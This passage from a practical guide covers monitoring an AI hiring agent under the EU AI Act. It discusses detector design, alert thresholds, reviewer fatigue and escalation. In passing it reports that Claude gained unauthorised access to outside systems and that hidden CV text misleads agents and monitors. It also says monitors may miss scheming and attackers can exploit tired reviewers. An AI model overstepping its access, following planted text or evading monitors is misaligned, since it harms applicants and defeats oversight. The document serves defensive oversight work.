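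Not every policy has to return 0 or 1. One of the examples in the paper divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the maximum on the scale. If the reference has sensitivity 3 out of 5, an outgoing e-mail scores 0.6. Another policy rises with the length of the session and might return 0.3 after 90 of 300 permitted steps. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores by multiplying the chances that each policy is *not* violated:

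1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.72

This equals the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent and the individual scores are true probabilities. Nobody has yet compared the scores with actual violation rates, so Kyvvu, the software company where all three authors work, treats them as a measure of severity rather than probabilities in the engine it has built on this model.

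Several low scores can also combine into a high one. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The paper says the combined score does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but it also lists this effect among its open problems.

The model also includes a budget for violations across all of an organisation's agents, but the budget counts only the score at the last step of each task. If the gateway lets through an e-mail with a score of 0.6 and the agent then finishes with a harmless database entry, the task ends with a score of 0 and the possible leak is not included in the total. A provider should count the highest score in the session instead.

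The shared record Σ matters when agents divide the work. Suppose one agent reads references and passes notes to a second agent, which writes the e-mails. The second agent's path contains no restricted read, so the policy depends on the shared record, which shows that the notes came from a restricted file.

Path policies fail when the path is incomplete or badly labelled. Someone has to mark the reference as restricted, and if a script reads the file and sends the e-mail within a single "run code" call, there is no sequence to check. Kaptein and colleagues present a concept without experiments, so their paper does not show how often such policies would catch real violations or delay harmless work.

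### Comparison with past behaviour

Statistical detectors compare an agent's current actions with its past ones, so they need no list of forbidden actions. The simplest useful score is the number of standard deviations between today's count and the past average.

Suppose that over ten working days the recruitment agent queried the staff database 17, 23, 18, 22, 18, 22, 19, 21, 20 and 20 times. The mean is 20. The standard deviation, which measures how far the days typically lie from the mean, is 2. On the eleventh day the agent makes 31 queries:

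(31 − 20) / 2 = 5.5

A score of 5.5 is far outside the usual range, but whether it should raise an alert depends on the cut-off the provider chooses. Too few queries can also indicate a problem. A day with no queries scores −10, and the database connection may have failed, leaving the agent to rank applicants without data it needs.

The score does not show what caused the difference. If twice as many people apply one day, the agent will make about 40 queries and score 10 even though nothing is wrong. The provider can avoid this by counting queries per hundred applications.

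Slow change is harder to detect. If the agent's daily query count rises by one every two weeks and the software always compares it with the previous ten days, the score stays low, even though the count goes from 20 to 46 in a year. To catch this, the provider could also keep the first month after release as a fixed baseline and compare each week with it. Neither baseline will reveal a fault that was already present in the first month, such as the rejections that never had approval.

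### A language model that reads the trace

Some problems don't show up in counts or permissions. For example, the recruitment agent might promise an applicant the job in an otherwise ordinary interview invitation. To detect such problems, a provider can give the trace to a language model with written instructions, such as "rate from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the agent exceeded its authority, and explain why". According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), such a reviewer may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates that monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning are becoming less dependable, so a provider should make sure that its reviewer can work from the actions alone.

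Because the reviewer is a language model, it may rate the same trace 4 today and 7 tomorrow. If hidden text in a CV misled the agent, it can also mislead the reviewer, because the trace includes that text. Using a different model as the reviewer should help a little, since the same text may not mislead both models.

Kaptein and colleagues want policies to return the same output every time, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. They therefore treat a language model's verdict as another step in the path, not as a policy. This means logging the rating with the reviewer's version and instructions. An auditor may not get the same rating again but can check what it was and what the gateway did with it.

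Reviewing every step with a language model is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run cheaper checks first. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system with three layers. The first can allow or block an action, the second can only allow it, and a language model decides the remaining cases. Such a system could allow the recruitment agent's thousands of ordinary licence lookups without a language model review and reserve the model for actions such as sending an e-mail with unusual wording.

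### How well detectors perform in experiments

Researchers have tested several detectors on agent traces since late 2025. Their results are hard to compare because the test data differ so much.

*TraceAegis* (2025) tests a detector that learns normal behaviour from an agent's traces and checks new traces against it. On the paper's own benchmark, which includes an agent that sorts patients in a clinic, the detector outperformed five language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B, in accuracy and F1. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, the share of real problems that a detector catches. The five models are now well behind the best, so a comparison with current models may turn out differently.

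*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis has an F1 above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. An F1 of 0.94 can describe a detector that catches 94% of problems and is right in 94% of its alerts, or one that catches every problem but has 11% false alerts. An employer might prefer the second detector for sick-leave queries and the first for oddly worded e-mails.

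The same paper summarises three other detectors:

- A classifier that uses 16 features of each trace detected up to 98% of silent failures, meaning faults that produce no error message.
- A detector for hidden instructions in tool descriptions reached 94% to 99% average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. It needs the model's attention weights, internal numbers that show which parts of the input the model drew on.
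- A classifier for attack patterns, which researchers trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data.

The first detector's 98% detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags every trace would catch 100%. The second detector needs attention weights, which most recruitment companies cannot access in a rented model. The third detector's 66.7% false-alarm rate would make it useless in an office, because two of every three ordinary sessions would raise an alert. That rate also shows how badly a detector trained on artificial data can perform on normal work. A provider should therefore test any detector on traces from its own agent before trusting a published figure.

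Detection also has to come in time. *Agent-Sentry* counts an attack as blocked only if the system stops it at or before the harmful action. *TrajAD* (2026) uses a specially trained language model to check the agent's thoughts, actions and observations at intervals. If the model finds an anomaly at step 12, the system stops the agent before step 13. This keeps the mistake from spreading to later steps, but if step 12 sent the rejection e-mail, the applicant has already received it.

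*TrajAD* concerns errors in the procedure an agent follows, while *Agent-Sentry* measures protection against attackers who plant instructions. A biased ranking is not a procedural error or an attack, so neither detector replaces the bias test.

### What AI developers report about their own monitoring

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff work with and has published some of the most detailed figures from actual use. In March 2026 it reported on five months of monitoring that covered tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which is for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, at most about one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. OpenAI sends the more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes.

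OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test because employees report only what they notice, and they may not notice the behaviour that matters most. The absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that the agents never schemed or that the monitor missed their scheming.

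The monitor can only flag sessions it covers. OpenAI put its coverage at 99.9% of internal coding traffic. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined the system as it stood on 21 July. The resulting estimate was that it covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because agents also do work other than coding. Employers should ask vendors which traffic a coverage figure is based on.

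OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company had expanded the monitoring into several layers by October. The first layer is a set of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal numbers. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and people respond to what these layers find. A recruitment company could not copy the probes, but it could follow the same order, starting with the checks that need the least compute.

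Anthropic has tried having Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then outputs whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

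On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. The method also targets misuse by users, and it may be less effective at catching an agent's own errors, since a model that has just misread a licence register may misread it again when it checks its work.

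The largest published search, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), was retrospective. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Simple software first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the software flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

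An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, was found only in August. Evidence can therefore be in a log for seven months before anyone finds it. By then, the German time limit for a discrimination claim would normally have passed.

### Blocking before an action and alerting after it

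A detector can prevent an action only if it runs beforehand. One that runs afterwards can still raise an alert, support an investigation or stop the agent's next step. AI developers use both kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats monitoring after the event separately from blocking measures such as sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI responded to an incident in its own tests with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring.

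Blocking is necessary where the harm is immediate or hard to undo. If the recruitment agent reads a sick-leave record, an alert five minutes later cannot undo the breach of privacy. An alert is also too late if the agent has sent an unapproved rejection and the applicant has read it. Both actions break clear rules, so a fixed rule or a path policy can block them within milliseconds.

Bias needs an alert rather than a block, because it shows only in the totals, not in any single action. A person has to review the totals and decide whether to pause the agent. If a CV contains hidden text, the software can set the CV aside and hold the shortlist until someone has checked the CV, because reading the file does no damage until the ranking reaches a recruiter.

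Delaying an action can also give a slower detector time to work. If the employer holds outgoing rejections in a queue for an hour, a language model can read each trace and a recruiter can respond before any rejection is sent. Even OpenAI's 30 minutes would then be fast enough. An extra hour matters little for a rejection that has already waited a week, but it would be a nuisance when an agent answers applicants' questions in a chat, so there the provider has to rely more on quick checks.

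Blocking an action can also harm people. If a rule wrongly refuses a licence lookup, the agent may treat a qualified nurse as unlicensed. If a rule wrongly blocks an interview invitation, she may miss the interview. A refusal that affects an applicant should therefore raise an alert. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in flag-only mode, where the software calculates the scores without acting on them. The provider then uses real sessions to check how much ordinary work the policy would have stopped.

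The provider also has to decide what happens if the detector stops working. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the agent must then stop too, wherever the law requires this control. The recruitment agent would only need to stop sending e-mails, querying databases and changing applications. It could go on extracting text from CVs it has already received, since that affects nobody until the agent uses the text.

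Some employers rent the whole agent from a vendor that gives them logs but no way to intervene. They can still block the agent's actions in the systems they run themselves. For example, if the employer's mail server accepts a rejection email only with a valid approval number, the agent cannot send one without that number, whatever the vendor's software does.

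## Setting alert thresholds

Most detectors produce a score, so someone has to set the threshold at which a person reviews the action. If the recruitment company sets it too low, its customers' staff will get hundreds of alerts about ordinary e-mails, but with too high a threshold, an e-mail that leaks a confidential reference may go unnoticed until somebody complains.

### Four decisions called "the threshold"

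People use the word "threshold" for four different decisions about a logged event:

| Decision | Question | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recording criterion | Does the event go into the log? | Every licence lookup does |
| Alert threshold | Does someone need to look at it? | Yes, if the register gave no answer and the agent is about to reject the applicant |
| Escalation criterion | Does the alert pass to a person with more authority? | Yes, if the same fault affects several applicants |
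| Reporting threshold | Must the company notify an authority? | Yes, if the fault led to one of the harms in Article 3(49) |

If a provider logs only the events that cross the alert threshold, it will have no record of what the detector missed. An alert raised only after a reportable incident comes too late to prevent the harm.

The AI Act sets no numerical alert threshold. Article 9(8) requires providers to test a high-risk system against "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance, but it concerns testing and gives no figures. Under the draft international logging standard, in the text that iTeh Standards publishes, a log entry can include a severity indicator for filtering or alerting, and the technical documentation must recommend how often and how widely to monitor relevant events. Kaptein and colleagues leave the cut-offs to each organisation. In their model, an action with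 a low score proceeds, one with a higher score pauses for a hint to the agent or a human decision, and one with the highest score is blocked and the task ends.

The provider has to choose the alert thresholds and justify them. A useful justification would include each threshold, the data behind it, the expected number of alerts per day and the person who approved it.

### Why most alerts about rare harms are false

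Suppose a hospital group runs many copies of the recruitment agent that together take 50,000 actions a day, 5 of them harmful. The group's detector catches 95% of harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of harmless actions. On an average day, it flags 4.75 harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones. Precision, the share of alerts that concern a real problem, is 4.75 out of about 505, or just under 1%.

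A stricter cut-off might reduce the detection rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.05%. Each day, the detector would flag 4 harmful actions and about 25 harmless ones, a precision of about 14%. The group would miss three more harmful actions every four days, but its staff would read 475 fewer false alerts each day.

This argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected staff to have stopped caring about them by then. His figures were assumptions, and he called for measurements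 to replace them.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the security centre of a US supercomputing institute between 2018 and 2022. The centre has nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. About 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule matched correctly but the event had a legitimate explanation.

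Harmless changes would trigger alerts for the recruitment agent too, for example when the employer's IT department moves the staff database and the agent's queries go to a table with a new name. The provider can remove these alerts without weakening detection by updating the list of approved tables, whereas raising the cut-off would also hide real problems. Lowering the cut-off has limits as well, because 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts at any cut-off.

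*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks hide the base-rate problem because they contain far more harmful cases than real traffic does. The detector with 95% detection and 1% false alarms has a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the actions are harmful, but only 1% on the hospital group's actions. An F1 score above 0.94, such as the one reported for TraceAegis, is therefore a poor guide to how many alerts an employer would get.

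Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for real agent actions. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a language model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, a fast filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With these rates, the hospital group would get about 200 false alerts a day and a precision of 2%. Anthropic can tolerate these rates because a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once and takes none of a person's time.

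Requiring two detectors to agree is another way to raise precision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* seeks a similar middle course between ignoring all signals and acting on every one, which is costly. If the hospital group had two independent detectors, each with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, they would jointly flag about 4.5 harmful and 5 harmless actions a day, for a precision of 47%. Real detectors are seldom independent, though. Two language models may well both flag an e-mail with unusual but harmless wording.

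### Comparing the cost of a review with the loss it averts

To choose between such settings, the provider can compare what a review costs with what it saves. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *e* the share of the loss that a review averts, and *c* the cost of the review. On average a review saves *p* × *e* × *L*, so it is worth doing if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*eL*)

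Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and costs €10, a leaked reference causes a loss of €2,000, and a review prevents half of that loss because some applicants will already have read the e-mail. The cut-off is 10 / (0.5 × 2,000) = 1%, so it is worth reviewing an e-mail with a 3% chance of leaking a reference but not one with a 0.5% chance.

With these values, the looser setting costs the hospital group €5,050 a day in reviews and averts €4,750 in losses, while the stricter one costs €290 and averts €4,000. The 476 alerts that only the looser setting raises contain 0.75 harmful actions, so each has a 0.16% chance of being real, far below the cut-off. The provider should apply the rule to these additional alerts, because average precision can be good even when many alerts are not worth reading.

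The share *e* is easy to forget. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much impact it has and how much effort the review takes. For example, a recruiter can correct a wrong interview time in seconds but can't judge from one trace whether the ranking model is biased. If both went to the recruiter because they had the same risk score, the recruiter would waste time on the ranking.

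The rule also requires real probabilities, which most detectors do not produce. If a detector gives an e-mail a score of 0.7, the provider should look up past e-mails with similar scores. If 2 in 100 of those were harmful, a score of 0.7 means a 2% probability of harm. The provider needs enough past traces labelled as harmful or harmless to do this.

### Irreversible actions

The cost rule, if applied carelessly, sets the cut-off too high for actions that nobody can undo. If a review takes place after an applicant has read her rejection, it might avert only 1% of the loss. The cut-off then rises to 10 / (0.01 × 2,000) = 50%, so irreversible actions would raise fewer alerts than reversible ones.

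When nobody can repair a loss later, the review has to come before the action. Such a loss is larger, but the earlier review might avert 90% of it. With *L* = €20,000, the cut-off falls to 10 / (0.9 × 20,000), or about 0.06%. Few detectors can reliably tell a probability of 0.06% from one of 0.03%, so a hard rule is more practical, with the software either holding every action of this kind for approval or blocking it.

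Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls such rules "hard denies". The company designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

A hard rule needs a narrow definition. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) set a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked. On 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost everything to a person. This result depends on the 50-to-1 ratio, as Turan acknowledges, and on a detector that did poorly on hard cases. If the recruitment company treated every e-mail as irreversible, it would end up with a similar policy.

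### Why money is a poor measure of fundamental rights

The company might set *L* at the salary an applicant loses. The cut-off for a surgeon who earns €100,000 would then be one fifth of the cut-off for a cleaner who earns €20,000, so the agent could take five times the risk with the cleaner, even though both have the same right to equal treatment. If an applicant would not have got the job anyway, the formula would put the loss from a discriminatory score at zero, although the draft standard on risk management counts interference with a right as a harm in itself.

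The employer pays for the review, but the applicant bears most of the loss. An employer that counts only its own expected costs, such as legal claims, will therefore set the cut-off too high.

A better approach is to first set limits that protect fundamental rights, which the agent may not exceed regardless of what a review costs. The cost rule can then divide the remaining review time among problems such as duplicate e-mails and wrong interview times, whose harm can fairly be measured in money.

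### How many alerts people can review

A full-time reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each alert can handle about 30 a day. The hospital group would need 17 reviewers at the looser setting and one at the stricter setting. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends working backwards from this capacity. A limit of 30 alerts per 50,000 actions means a false-alarm rate of at most 0.06%.

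Reviewers also become less careful as alerts accumulate. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the result to justify making automatic approval the default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but the decline within sessions is still a serious warning for an employer whose recruiters approve rejections all day.

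Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of its proposed plans. Reviewing a plan is different from granting a permission, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

Hospitals have studied alert fatigue for much longer. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the healthcare system. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of UK hospitals in which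 nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses rated themselves at a single point in time, so the study cannot prove that the alerts caused the difference.

Reviewers can have a high override rate without being careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate or a known exception. A recruiter who dismisses 97% of alerts may be right every time if only 3% are real. The employer can check whether reviewers are being careful by occasionally inserting harmless test alerts, such as one for an invented e-mail that quotes a confidential reference, and counting how many they catch.

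The remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two causes: overload from the amount and complexity of work, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. An overloaded recruiter needs fewer alerts or more colleagues. If the recruiter is desensitised, the software could combine 40 failed licence lookups from one register outage into a single alert.

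Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Extra alerts can therefore make a system less safe if real reviewers tire at this rate, though the simulation does not show that they do.

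An attacker could exploit this fatigue. In the same simulation, a cautious policy sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. Under a policy that sent only 26%, such attacks didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Someone trying to get a manipulated CV past a recruiter could first submit dozens of applications with harmless hidden text. Grouping similar alerts would make this harder, as long as the software still scans each CV separately.

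Some systems use two cut-offs, so that people review only the uncertain cases between them. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds that with a fixed review budget, reviewing the cases with probabilities closest to 50% works best. This makes sense if both kinds of error are equally bad. For the recruitment agent, a leaked reference is far worse than a delayed e-mail, so the range for human review should start at a much lower probability.

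### Calibrating a cut-off on past traces

The provider can set a cut-off for a given false-alarm rate using past sessions that people have checked and found harmless. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, guarantee that the probability of a false alarm is no higher than the chosen rate, provided new harmless sessions come from the same conditions as the past ones. With 99 past sessions and a 5% rate, the provider ranks their scores and puts the cut-off at the fifth highest. A new harmless session's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it lands in the top five and raises an alert is at most 5%.

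This 5% is an average over the sets of 99 sessions the provider might have drawn, and an unlucky set could produce a cut-off with a higher false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with 95% confidence. For a 5% limit, it needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. By the same formula, the hospital group's limit of 0.05% needs about 5,990. Actions from one long session are not independent, so 5,990 of them would not be enough.

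The provider also has to decide whether the limit applies to each action or to a whole session. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 40% over ten independent steps. Even at 0.05% per action, 39% of harmless sessions with 1,000 actions would raise at least one false alert.

The guarantee fails if conditions change. Gao set cut-offs for a 10% false-alarm limit on a benchmark of agents that attackers try to mislead. Two detectors then raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20% of the test cases with harmless attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the smaller one only about once in 600 tries, so the test cases evidently differed from the calibration cases. A new kind of job or a new CV template could cause the same problem for the recruitment agent. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs unlike anything in the calibration data.

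Conformal calibration of this kind limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector catches anything. One of Gao's detectors scored a randomly chosen harmful attempt higher than a harmless one 92% of the time. But at the cut-off for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set conformal cut-offs for a 10% false-alarm limit in 48 runs, and in 25 of them the detector raised no alerts. In its best setting, the method had a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 9%.

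The monitor in *PrefixGuard* raised no alerts because its scores were too coarse. So many successful runs reached the highest risk level that any permitted cut-off had to lie above it. A language model that rates traces from 0 to 10 could have the same problem. If it gives 3% of harmless traces a 10, the provider can only have a false-alarm rate of zero or at least 3%. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, set limits of 10% for flagging harmless sessions and 1% for blocking them. The flag rates stayed between 6.5% and 7.6%, but two of the three block rates exceeded the limit, at 1.5% and 1.9%, because too many harmless sessions had the top score.

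### Harms too rare to measure

The provider may have thousands of harmless sessions but only a handful of harmful ones, or none. By the "rule of three", if something never happens in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). *Agentic Commerce Bench* applies this to 0 false alarms in 80 cases and reports a rate of up to 3.8%. If the recruitment agent leaked no references in 3,000 sessions, its leak rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

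Detection rates are just as uncertain. Anthropic missed 17% of harmful actions, but that figure is based on 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Synthetic cases increase the sample but may be too easy to detect. The same system missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, though those attempts covered a narrower type of harm, which may explain part of the difference. The provider should still test with synthetic leaks, since a detector that misses obvious ones is useless, but it shouldn't use the result to estimate how many real leaks the detector will catch. Where the harm is serious and real examples are missing, a hard rule is safer than a guessed cut-off.

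### Detecting slow changes with CUSUM

A cut-off on single actions or days misses small changes that persist, a problem that Kaptein and colleagues leave open. The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become noticeable:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + excess − *k*), with an alarm when *S* passes *h*

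The excess is today's value minus the normal one. The allowance *k* is the deviation that the test ignores each day, and *h* is the alarm level. Suppose the recruitment agent normally rejects 60% of applicants, but after an unnoticed change it rejects 65%. With *k* = 2.5 and *h* = 10, the sum develops like this:

| Day | Excess (percentage points) | *S* | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | No |
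| 2 | 5 | 5.0 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 7.5 | No |
| 4 | 5 | 10.0 | No, *S* has only reached *h* |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | Yes |

A rule that alerted only when the daily rate rose by 10 points would never have triggered. CUSUM also detects gradual changes. If the rejection rate rises by 0.1 points a day, it raises an alarm on day 39, when the rate is 3.9 points above normal.

A common choice for *k* is half the change the provider wants to detect. A higher *h* reduces false alarms but delays the warning. Permanent rises smaller than *k* never trigger an alarm. Detecting a fall in the rejection rate requires a second sum that counts in the other direction.

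The values in the example suit a large employer. Chance typically moves the daily rejection rate by about 1.5 percentage points when there are 1,000 applications a day, but by about 7 points when there are 50. An employer with 50 a day would soon get false alarms from the same settings and should use weekly or monthly figures instead. As with daily query counts, an alarm may have a harmless cause, such as a new advertisement that attracted many people without a nursing licence.

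### Model updates and differences between groups

A new model can make a detector's cut-off wrong even if the detector has not changed. The model may write longer e-mails or query the database in a different order, and harmless actions may get higher scores as a result. After an update, the provider should rerun its fixed test applications, collect fresh harmless traces and recalibrate the cut-offs that depend on past behaviour. Until the provider has enough traces, reviewers can check a larger random sample of actions. Hard rules stay in force throughout because they don't depend on past behaviour.

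The provider should not reset the baseline rejection rate in the same way. If five updates each raise the rate by 2 points and the provider resets the baseline every time, CUSUM with *k* = 2.5 never triggers an alarm, although the rate has risen by 10 points. With the original baseline, the alarm comes seven days after the second update. The log should record changes to baselines and cut-offs as it does changes to the agent, because raising a cut-off can hide a problem as effectively as deleting an entry.

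An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for one group. In Gao's test, one detector raised false alarms in 2.7% of harmless cases overall but in 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Suppose the scanner for hidden text wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 CVs, or 2%. Because files prepared for screen readers contain hidden image descriptions, 11 of the 20 are among the 100 such files and only 9 are among the other 900. Applicants who use screen readers would then wait for a manual check eleven times as often as everyone else.

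The best solution is to make the scanner recognise ordinary accessibility text. A separate cut-off for files containing such text would reduce the false alarms, but the scanner would miss more real manipulation in them. Setting cut-offs by disability or sex would be worse, since the employer would have to collect that information about every applicant, and the different treatment might be unlawful. Separate cut-offs also need separate calibration data, so with a 5% limit the provider would need at least 59 checked files of each type.

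### Alert thresholds for the recruitment agent

The table below gives possible thresholds for the hospital group, which receives 1,000 applications a day and has one full-time reviewer. The numbers are invented, and the group would test them in flag-only mode first. They would produce about 26 alerts on an ordinary day, slightly fewer than the reviewer can handle, which leaves some room for unusual days.

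The threshold for bias is deliberately sensitive. EU law sets no figure, so the 80% ratio comes from a US rule of thumb for comparing selection rates. A gap counts if chance would produce it less than 20% of the time, whereas statisticians often use a limit of 5%. In the earlier example with 50 applications a month, the higher limit would raise an alert after six months instead of about a year. The group will get some false alerts, but checking a monthly report is a small burden compared with another six months of unfair rankings.

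| Event | Alert threshold | Basis | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query to a table outside the approved list | Every attempt; the gateway refuses it | Hard rule, because nobody can undo a breach of privacy | 2 a day |
| Rejection without a valid approval | Every attempt; the gateway holds the e-mail | Hard rule | 1 a day |
| Rejection after a licence lookup with no clear answer | Every case, before the e-mail goes out | Hard rule | 4 a day |
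| Hidden text in a CV | A score that at most 0.5% of harmless CVs exceed | Calibration on at least 598 checked CVs of each file type | 6 a day |
| Unusual content in another outgoing e-mail | Probability of harm above 1% | Cost rule | 12 a day |
| Bulk approval of rejections | More than 20 in a row at under 10 seconds each | Judgement, to be revised after a trial | 1 a day |
| Staff-database queries per hundred applications | More than 3 standard deviations from the normal rate | About one false alert a year if the daily figures follow a bell curve | A few a year |
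| Change in the rejection rate | CUSUM with *k* = 2.5 and *h* = 10, in both directions | Detects a lasting change of 5 points in five days | A few a year |
| Shortlisting rates by group, checked monthly | One group's rate is below 80% of another's, and chance would produce such a gap less than 20% of the time | Protection of a fundamental right, whatever the review costs | A few a year |
| Scheduled check without a result | Every missing result | Hard rule, because a silent detector looks like a safe agent | A few a year |

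## Escalating an alert and stopping the agent

With these thresholds, the hospital group's reviewer gets about 26 alerts a day. The reviewer has to work out what went wrong, decide whether to stop the agent and know whom to call. The AI Act specifies what the people involved must be able to do but leaves the procedure to the companies.

### What the law requires

Article 14 is mainly a design duty for the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable the people whom the deployer assigns to this task to:

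- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must help recruiters stay aware of automation bias but does not have to show that they resist it. The article does not require a person to approve every action. Only remote biometric identification normally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

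The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the recruitment agent, the provider could build the stop button and draft an escalation procedure, and the employer would fill in the names and telephone numbers.

Article 26(2) requires the people in that procedure to have competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who must ask a manager before pressing the stop button lacks the authority to stop the agent, even if well trained.

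Article 26(5), as the European Commission publishes it, requires the deployer, here the employer, to monitor the system using the provider's instructions. The deployer must suspend use and notify others if it has reason to consider, even without proof, that correct use may present a risk. "Risk" has the narrow sense of Article 79(1), which borrows a definition from EU product law and covers only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. A ranking that probably disadvantages women would meet that test, but one wrong interview time would not.

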